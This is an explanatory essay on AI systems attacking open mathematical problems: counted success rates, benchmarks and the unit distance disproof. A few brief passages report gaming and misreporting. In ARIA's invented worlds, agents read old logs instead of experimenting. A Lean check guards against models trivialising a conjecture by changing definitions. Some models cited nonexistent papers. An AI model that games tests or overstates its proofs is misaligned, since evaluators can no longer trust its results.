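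In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack an ability Einstein needed. Zahavy grants that they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at proving things from given assumptions. But Einstein had little data to find patterns in and had to come up with the assumptions himself, which Zahavy calls a "jump". This is an argument about how models work, and researchers could in principle test it with a model trained on old texts.

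Such models have shown much more modest results so far. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. It was the largest model of its kind they knew of in April 2026. They list later inventions that could serve as tests, including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but do not report testing the model on these or on relativity.

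One experiment tested whether models trained on such old text could learn to write Python, a programming language created decades after their cut-off. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing one character, a plus sign, to a minus.

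Choosing a cutoff date doesn't keep out all later knowledge, because some documents carry the wrong date and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany still got into talkie. A few misdated pages on relativity could ruin Hassabis's test. Training talkie to hold a conversation brought in more modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge its answers and to write practice conversations with it.

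The old texts are also hard to read. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer scanning software based on AI is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

An earlier cut-off leaves even less text to train on. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla built to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, less than a tenth of talkie's data. A model for the relativity test would also need texts in German, French and Italian, because much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein used was written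 in those languages.

We would learn little about Zahavy's argument if models this small failed, since models of the same size trained on modern text can't do research-level physics either. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far behind the models that solve open problems in 2026.

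Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing models in simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, gives AI agents worlds with hidden rules to discover, which lets it test current models at full strength. Newer models have already improved a great deal on *DiscoverPhysics*, a similar benchmark. Information can leak in invented worlds too. In ARIA's early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

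## How often do models solve open problems when failures are counted?

People who announce that a model has solved an open problem usually describe only the attempt that worked, whereas researchers who run controlled experiments record every attempt. The announcements therefore show that models can solve such problems, but not how often they do.

### Why announced successes mislead

Adamczewski and Bloom summarise a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao gave four reasons for caution. Failures go unreported, companies often don't disclose the cost, outsiders don't know how much human mathematicians helped, and part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

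OpenAI's announcement of ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026 illustrates the first two. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. But the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. If one attempt in 20 succeeded and all attempts cost the same, each solution cost $4,000 once failures are counted.

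Human help can be just as hard to see. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a news roundup from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reports that the prompt for one problem included an instruction to try a "BSS barrier type argument". That instruction specified the technique, and choosing a technique can be a large part of solving a problem.

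Tao treats contamination as a scale from copying a known solution to recombining known techniques. GPT-5's proof about parity checks may belong at the copying end, and the proof of Erdős problem 728 somewhere in the middle. Testing models only on open problems rules out copying, if the problems really are open, but does little to show where on the rest of the scale a solution belongs.

A problem's age is also a poor guide to its difficulty. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that people may never have seriously tried to solve an Erdős problem that has been open for 50 years. In January 2026, Tao estimated that AI tools could solve 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

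Measuring a success rate requires fixing the list of problems in advance, giving every model the same budget and counting all the failures. Several groups did most or all of this in 2026.

### A search through 353 Erdős statements

The first large test used formal proofs. In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported running a system called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problem statements that people had written in Lean for a public collection.

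The system keeps a pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps still missing. As Adamczewski describes it, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a sketch from the pool, change it and read Lean's error messages. They can send a single missing step to AlphaProof, a program that searches through sequences of Lean steps. The search ends when a sketch has no missing steps and passes a final check.

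The system resolved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. Lean checked every step of those nine proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, the system disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138. The full set of 353 statements also represents fewer than 353 problems, since it includes separate parts and easier or harder versions of the same problem.

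The elaborate search may not have been essential. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service for writing Lean proofs, notes that a basic loop matched all nine successes in the same study. The loop, in which a model repeatedly wrote a proof and Lean checked it, cost more on the hardest problems.

Using Lean spared people a lot of reading. When Feng and colleagues ran Gemini on 700 Erdős problems, it answered in ordinary prose, which Lean can't check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions the study marked correct or incorrect were "meaningfully correct". At that rate, an expert has to read about 15 solutions to find one that is.

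Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the 492 conjectures they had taken from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and resolved 44, or 9%. As noted earlier, some of the Lean versions were easy to disprove because they contained mistakes.

### Research problems with unpublished solutions

Mathematicians in the First Proof project chose questions from their own research that they had already answered, but whose proofs nobody had published or put online. These problems aren't strictly open, but they are certain to have solutions, and no model can have read those solutions.

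*First Proof* (2026) presents the first ten problems, with the answers posted in encrypted form, and describes them as a test of the last stage of research, after the question has been chosen. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the models his group tried solved two of the ten completely, and that these two were close to results already in the literature. On Blumberg's own problem, the models guessed the right formula and followed the outline of a published proof of an easier version, but made various small errors. Several models cited papers that don't exist.

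OpenAI's internal model did better, but under looser conditions, with people suggesting retries and selecting among its attempts. OpenAI first claimed six correct solutions, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) later reported at least five.

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers four systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from universities. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to draft a proof, criticise it and try again. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them, with two or three experts reading each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission needed at most minor revisions.

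*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best of four systems got six or seven problems right, depending on how one counts. The four systems' combined score was seven.

A third round in October 2026 used ten new problems with solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, called directly, solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Another system solved the remaining problem.

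The other three systems did much worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists four correct solutions for a harness called MerLean, three for one built on Claude Opus 5.5, and none for one built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The Claude system submitted answers to only five problems. That was partly a sensible response to the scoring, because a wrong proof could now lose points while a blank answer scored zero.

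A correct proof was not always a publishable one. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

### Sixty-eight problems that experts care about

Thomas Bloom had long objected to treating Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, because many of the ones that models solved were obscure. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he picked the 68 most difficult and interesting conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He guessed that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

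A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program then checks that the proof is of exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions. Without this check, a model could cheat by changing a definition to make the conjecture trivial.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. The other four models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none.

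GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 in that run, but the success didn't count. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405.

Two of the 68 attempts succeeded, at $300 per attempt, so each solution cost about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom then spent far more on GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups, to see what else it could solve. Total spending passed $220,000, and the number of resolved conjectures rose to five.

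| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each of the five successes cost about $44,000 when the failures are included. The prices in the last column exclude the failures, as an announcement of successes alone would have.

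The requirement to write in Lean probably makes these scores too low, because models may have to prove known theorems again. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Lean can also run out of time. When *h1* (2026) tested a newer prover on six of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted, every attempt at problem 125 failed for this reason.

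### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The largest set of attempts came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 and this time also said roughly how many problems the model had tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

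The model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems, which is still roughly 234 problems in a single release.

Almost all the results came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But OpenAI states that one of the strongest, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from its standard procedure. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance the prompt contained for the others.

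Some papers had errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three in less than 24 hours. None of the three had a Lean proof. Fourteen other papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

"Checked in Lean" meant different things for different papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share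 of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

Even a complete Lean proof may prove the wrong statement. A model disproved the OEIS conjecture, for example, by using zero, which the Lean statement should have excluded. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is false if zero is allowed, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such a mistake quickly, though some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically checked the statements in OpenAI's release, but according to Xena, there was no reason to expect them to fail such a check.

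OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000.

That figure seems to leave out the problems the model failed to solve. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as the average success, the total would be between $400,000 and $4 million, or between $1,700 and $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions. This range is wide, but it includes the roughly $10,000 that a solution cost in *FrontierMath Erdős*, whereas the figure for the average success was ten to a hundred times lower. Failed attempts may well have run for longer than successful ones, which would raise the estimate.

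Proofs of easier problems can be cheap. Running the service described in *Eureka* on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics contest, costs 17 cents per problem in token charges, including every failed attempt.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the main results by date. The August OEIS row comes from Adamczewski's test, described earlier, of how many of the same conjectures newer models could resolve.

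| Problems and how people chose them | Model and date | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the authors' own research, with unpublished proofs | public models, February 2026 | no common limit | 2 of 10 |
| 353 Erdős statements, all those then in the Lean collection | AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | — | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | — | 44 (9%) |
| 10 more with unpublished proofs | four systems, June 2026 | $117 for the OpenAI model, $3,200 for ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 by at least one system |
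| 100 of the 492 OEIS conjectures, picked at random | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | $200 each | 43% to 44% |
| 68 Erdős conjectures, picked for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | $300 each | 2 (3%) |
| the same 68 | four other models, August 2026 | $300 each | 0 |
| the same 68, with extra attempts | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | over $220,000 in total | 5 (7%) |
| 10 more with unpublished proofs of at most 12 pages | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | $36 in total | 7 of 10 |
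| the same 10 | ProofCouncil, October 2026 | $1,888 in total | 9 of 10 |
| about 4,000 open problems posed by OpenAI | unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | 372 with results (9%), about 234 fully solved (6%) |

The rates in the last column depend heavily on which problems were tried, so their rise, sharp fall and second rise don't show that models got better or worse. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten First Proof problems (70%) for a total of $36, but two of Bloom's 68 (3%) with up to $300 for each. The First Proof problems had short solutions that somebody had already found, and the model could search the web and answer in prose. People had failed for decades to solve most of Bloom's problems, which might have no short solutions.

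Even the three rounds of First Proof don't form a consistent series. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Comparisons on the same problems are more useful, and they suggest that newer models made a large difference. On the OEIS conjectures, the success rate rose from 9% for AlphaProof Nexus in May to 43% or 44% for Adamczewski's agent in August, even though Adamczewski's agent was far simpler, a loop with three tools. Some of that gain may come from differences in budget, or from models finding more of the mistakes in the Lean statements.

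Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the other four models on Bloom's conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while each of the other models tried both and failed. Without the repeated attempts, two problems solved against none would be weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better, because a model that could solve 3% of such problems would still solve none of 68 about one time in eight.

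Larger budgets also helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. In the third round of First Proof, ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and solved two more problems. On the OEIS conjectures, spending ten times as much raised the share solved by roughly ten percentage points. On Bloom's list, spending about eleven times as much raised the number solved from two to five.

Extra money seems to help mainly with problems that a model can already solve some of the time, such as problems 548 and 571. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, with two to five attempts at each. If five of those 56 had a one-in-three chance of being solved per attempt, like problem 548, the chance of three attempts at each all failing would be only about 1 in 440, so most of the 56 were probably well out of its reach at those budgets.

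By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's website for the benchmark, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month. The list includes solutions by anybody, with any budget and any amount of help, so it doesn't give a success rate for any one model. OpenAI's model also had an easier task in one respect, because OpenAI could publish a proof in prose and leave the Lean version for later.

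## How did a model disprove the unit distance conjecture?

The best-documented case of a model solving an open problem is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the prompt and the model's final answer. Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and commented on it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues).

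### Unit distances on a grid

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can have at most seven such pairs. For large n nobody knows the exact maximum, so mathematicians study how fast it grows.

A square grid is a good starting point, and the number of pairs of points one unit apart depends heavily on its spacing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* compares several spacings. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column. It is also one unit from any point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5².

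| Grid spacing | Points one unit from a point far from the edge | Unit pairs in a 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The spacing 1/√65 gives many pairs of points at distance 1 because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². It gives fewer pairs than 1/5 on this small grid because more of the steps lead off the edge, but it gives more on larger grids.

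To find good spacings, we can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Gaussian integers factor much as ordinary whole numbers do, but some ordinary primes split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and quarter turns point each one in four directions, which makes 16 steps.

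Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of steps. But a prime p also multiplies the squared length of the steps by p, so the grid needs about p times as many points to hold them. If all the primes were about the size of p, each point would have roughly n^(log 2 / log p) neighbours at distance one. For p = 17, the exponent is about 0.24. But there are few small primes, so p has to increase as n grows, and the exponent falls towards zero.

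Paul Erdős worked this out in 1946 and proved that some arrangements have at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit pairs, for some constant c > 0. The extra term in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly (log log n is only about 5.4 when n is 10^100), but it does shrink to nothing. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In other words, for any fixed δ > 0, however small, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1 + δ). Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

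The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), far above what the conjecture predicts. Most experts still believed the conjecture. Nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane. To disprove it, someone had to find arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs for one fixed δ > 0.

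### Number systems of growing degree

Erdős's construction does not disprove the conjecture because it runs out of small primes. The model's construction keeps the same primes and gets more factors from each by changing the number system.

Adding √3 to the Gaussian integers gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3. Each is specified by four whole numbers, so the system has degree 4, while the Gaussian integers have degree 2. The prime 13 now splits into four factors, which form two mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives four possibilities instead of two. In a system of degree D, a suitable prime splits into D/2 pairs and gives 2^(D/2) possibilities.

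The number of points needed also rises with the degree. Terence Tao gives a rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. With t primes of about size p, there are 2^(Dt/2) steps, and the arrangement needs about p^(Dt/2) points to hold them. Each point therefore has about

2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2 / log p)

neighbours at distance one. D and t have dropped out of the exponent, and only the size of the primes matters. Erdős fixed D and let t grow, which forces the primes to grow. The model fixed the primes and let D grow, so in this rough calculation the exponent never shrinks.

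If we plotted every number in such a system as a point in the plane, infinitely many would fall inside any disc around zero, however small. For example, 2 − √3 is about 0.27, and its powers get closer and closer to zero. But each number has a partner, in which −√3 replaces √3. The partner of 2 − √3 is 2 + √3, about 3.73, and its powers grow quickly. Using both values as coordinates spreads the numbers out into a regular grid in a space with more dimensions.

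In a system of degree D, the grid has D dimensions and each number has D/2 such values, each a point in the plane. The proof shifts the grid to a good position, then takes the grid points whose values all lie within distance R of zero. It plots only the first value of each, and no two grid points land on the same spot.

The steps between points must have length 1 in every value, because otherwise adding a step could move a point far outside the region. Each number system in the proof is a system of real numbers with i added. In such a system, a number with length 1 in one value has length 1 in all of them. Dividing a number by its mirror image produces such a step. For example, dividing the Gaussian integer 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the step three across and four up on the grid with spacing 1/5.

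### How class field towers keep the points together

Tao's calculation is optimistic because it assumes that numbers in these systems factor in only one way, as whole numbers do, which isn't true in most systems of high degree. Mathematicians instead work with sets of numbers called ideals. These sets do factor uniquely, but an ideal doesn't always correspond to a single number.

The proof deals with this by sorting the ideals into classes. The ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to an actual number. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(Dt/2) ideals, so if there are h classes, some class must contain at least 2^(Dt/2)/h of them. Comparing one ideal in that class with all the others in it yields that many steps. The loss of a factor of h could cancel the whole gain.

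The size of h depends on the discriminant, a number that also measures how thinly the grid points are spread through their space. In most sequences of number systems, the discriminant grows so fast with the degree that the losses win. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build class field towers, sequences of number systems, each containing the last, that never end and whose points don't become too sparse. In the towers that the model used, h is at most H^(D/2), where H stays the same all the way up. At least

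(2^t / H)^(D/2)

steps therefore survive. If 2^t is larger than H, this number grows exponentially with the degree. The number of points grows at most exponentially too, so the number of neighbours is at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the disproof requires.

The remaining step is to make enough primes split at every level without ending the tower. The tower's symmetries form a group. We can describe this group with generators, which combine to give all the symmetries, and relations, which are equations that the generators obey. Golod and Shafarevich proved that a finite group of the relevant kind with d generators needs more than d²/4 relations. The group for the model's tower starts with roughly as many relations as generators, and forcing one more prime to split adds three relations. With 100 generators, a finite group would need more than 2,500 relations. Forcing 100 primes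 to split would bring the total to only about 400, so the group is infinite and the tower never ends.

The base of the tower is built from ℓ primes. The number of other primes that can be forced to split grows like ℓ², while the logarithm of H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so 2^t is larger than H when ℓ is large enough.

In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) compares the unit distance proof to a standard trick. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums of two members but only 25 distinct differences. Lists of d members of the set have 26^d sums and 25^d differences, so the ratio of sums to differences grows without limit as d increases. The unit distance proof also multiplies a small advantage by raising the dimension, but it has the added difficulty of getting the points back into the plane.

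### How large is the gain?

The model proved that some δ > 0 exists but didn't calculate its value. Alon and colleagues got about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ from their simplified proof. They wanted a short argument and chose parameters that only just made it work. With that δ, doubling the guaranteed number of neighbours per point would require multiplying the number of points by a number with about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

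In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and reached δ = 0.014114. According to The Decoder, Sawin explains this as roughly one percent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. With this δ, the number of pairs per point doubles when the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹.

Sawin's improvement came partly from letting the chosen primes split into somewhat fewer factors, which makes the towers much easier to build. Others then searched for better parameters by computer. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) reports one such search, by someone who is not a specialist in this kind of number theory. By July 2026 the best known δ was about 0.0358, according to Tao's post, while the upper bound still allows values up to 1/3.

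Any fixed gain disproves the conjecture, but these arrangements have no advantage at sizes anyone could draw. One small example of the same type has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit pairs, fewer than the 7,632 unit pairs in a square grid of 1,296 points.

### What was already in the literature

Nearly every ingredient of the proof had appeared in print, mostly in work on other problems:

- Erdős's construction can be read as a statement about the Gaussian integers, and other researchers had already counted numbers of length 1 in larger systems of fixed degree.
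- Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes in a similar way in 2007, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan.
- Golod and Shafarevich had built the towers in 1964.
- Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, later joined by Ravi Ramakrishna, had shown how to make chosen primes split all the way up such a tower.
- Hendrik Lenstra had used these towers in the 1980s to build error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres in spaces of many dimensions.

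The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about points in the plane. High-dimensional grids are a natural tool for codes and sphere packings, which are also high-dimensional, but nobody had a similar reason to look for them in a two-dimensional problem.

Like Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, the disproof joined two literatures. But the model also had to set up a construction with many adjustable parts and show that its gains exceeded its losses. In the terms Sun and colleagues use for their mathematics test, this is compositional generalisation, but much harder than any their small models managed. It also counts as transformative if one thinks that fixing the primes and varying the degree replaces Erdős's method rather than extending it.

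Mathematicians have since simplified the model's proof. The original forced many primes to split at once, which took some delicate counting. After reading it, Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if one uses a high power of it. Alon and colleagues give an example that builds the tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and needs only 101 to split. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. With these changes, the proof fits into a few pages for a reader who has taken a first graduate course in the subject.

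### Why experts had reason to stop

Moving from the Gaussian integers to other number systems is a natural step, and some number theorists had started to take it. But in the companion paper, Sawin explains that the obvious approach, fixing one new number system and taking larger and larger numbers from it, gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever system one chooses. A mathematician who tried degree 4 and then degree 6 would see no improvement, and would reasonably conclude that the choice of system doesn't matter.

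Tao's rough formula shows why. When the degree is fixed, it cancels out and the primes have to keep growing. The advantage appears only when the degree grows while the primes stay small, and nothing in the results for fixed degrees suggests this.

Jacob Tsimerman had gone further. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he briefly tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of number systems, but with bounded degree. Letting the degree grow came up as a possibility, but Tsimerman calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires choosing how large the primes and the region should be and how completely the primes should split, and any wrong choice can ruin the construction. He suspects that AI has an edge because it can explore such options for longer without getting overwhelmed, though not yet reliably.

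A later result suggests that there was an intermediate step on the way to OpenAI's construction. Tao reports that somebody used Anthropic's Mythos model to find a weaker construction, which gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs after some tuning. It adds many ordinary square roots to the Gaussian integers and lets the degree and the number of primes grow together, so it needs no class field towers. Tao can imagine a history in which someone found this version first and then improved it to OpenAI's. The idea might then have looked less like a leap, but no person or model found the weaker version first.

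### What the record shows about the search

An AI wrote the prompt, which stated the problem and asked for a complete proof or disproof, with no credit for partial progress. It didn't hint at number theory or indicate which answer was right. People at OpenAI began to study the model's answer closely only after an automated grader judged it likely to be correct.

According to OpenAI (2026), the model was built for general reasoning and had no special training for mathematics and no software to guide its search for a proof. OpenAI later ran it on the problem again with different amounts of computation, and Understanding AI reports that it succeeded about half the time with the largest amount. So the first success was not a fluke, at least for a model given that much computation.

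Arul Shankar found that the model spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample, even though experts widely believed the conjecture. It tried ideas from many parts of mathematics and dropped them quickly, but once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof. Shankar concludes that the model had some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a bias towards constructions, and that it is capable of "original ingenious ideas".

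Alon and colleagues quote a passage that shows the change of direction. In it, the model writes that the best arrangements can in principle use algebraic numbers, but perhaps of enormous degree. It then suggests that this may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields deserve a closer look.

This evidence has gaps. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* points out that OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how many dead ends the model explored or whether the idea arrived as abruptly as it seems to. The magazine also quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of computing, who objects that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. OpenAI's paper does include the prompt, but the training data and the amount of computing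 remain undisclosed.

OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, including this one, and didn't say how it did on the others. Like Tao, Melanie Matchett Wood warns about unreported failures. She also expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

Wood is also troubled that the model's answer names the classical theorems but doesn't credit Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, although OpenAI's edited paper does. When a mathematician leaves out closely related work, colleagues assume that the person didn't know about it, but they can't assume that about a model trained on much of the literature. Based on the chain of thought, Wang thinks the model likely drew on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's papers.

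### What a person would have needed

Bloom thinks people missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician would have had to:

- spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture in the first place
- try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős always said it was true
- believe that other number systems were worth exploring at length
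- know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems could supply the towers

The model met all four conditions, but the prompt had already taken care of the first and made the second easier by treating a proof and a disproof as equally acceptable. The other two are better evidence of what the model can do. It kept working on an approach that experts had reason to drop, and it identified which theorems from a distant field would complete the argument.

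Wood believes that experts like those who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier, asked them for one, and had them work for as long as they later spent studying the model's proof. But without that proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them.

This is plausible, since the same people simplified and improved the proof within days. But Wood's imaginary team has a large advantage, because someone has told it that a counterexample is worth looking for. Tsimerman, who had tried and failed, also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

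Daniel Litt concludes that specialisation has a drawback if well-known problems stay open because their solutions lie in a field that the people working on them don't know. Models, by contrast, can go through a whole list of problems and try each one with tools from every field.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

Timothy Gowers at first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". Learning the next day that it was a disproof came as a relief. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas Gowers could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. (He doesn't say that this is what happened.)

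To make that intuition more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof by the length of the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He and colleagues at Cambridge call this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a standard measure of how briefly a computer program can describe something. Ideas already in the literature add little or nothing to the list, because the expert knows them or can look them up. The length would therefore measure how close a proof is to existing ideas, for which there is otherwise no unit.

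Hints are measured in bits. An expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible hints in turn, so Gowers suggests a score of roughly

2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof with the hint in hand. A 10-bit hint saves trying about a thousand possibilities, and a 20-bit hint saves about a million.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers proposes a list that begins like this:

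1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number systems of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

The first hint, to look for a disproof, gives more information to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. It gives one bit to someone who thinks a proof and a disproof are equally likely, but four bits to an expert who gave a disproof one chance in 16. Gowers says that he had thought a little about the problem and that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

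The second hint applies to many problems, so it would have a short code. It leads from the grid to the Gaussian integers and then to larger number systems. The third came from Sawin, whom Gowers asked for help with the number theory. Sawin thought it would bring an expert much closer but probably wouldn't turn the rest into an exercise, so the full list has more than three hints. Gowers's impression is that the list is still fairly short.

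Consistent with this view, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, later found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could disprove the conjecture when given a small hint.

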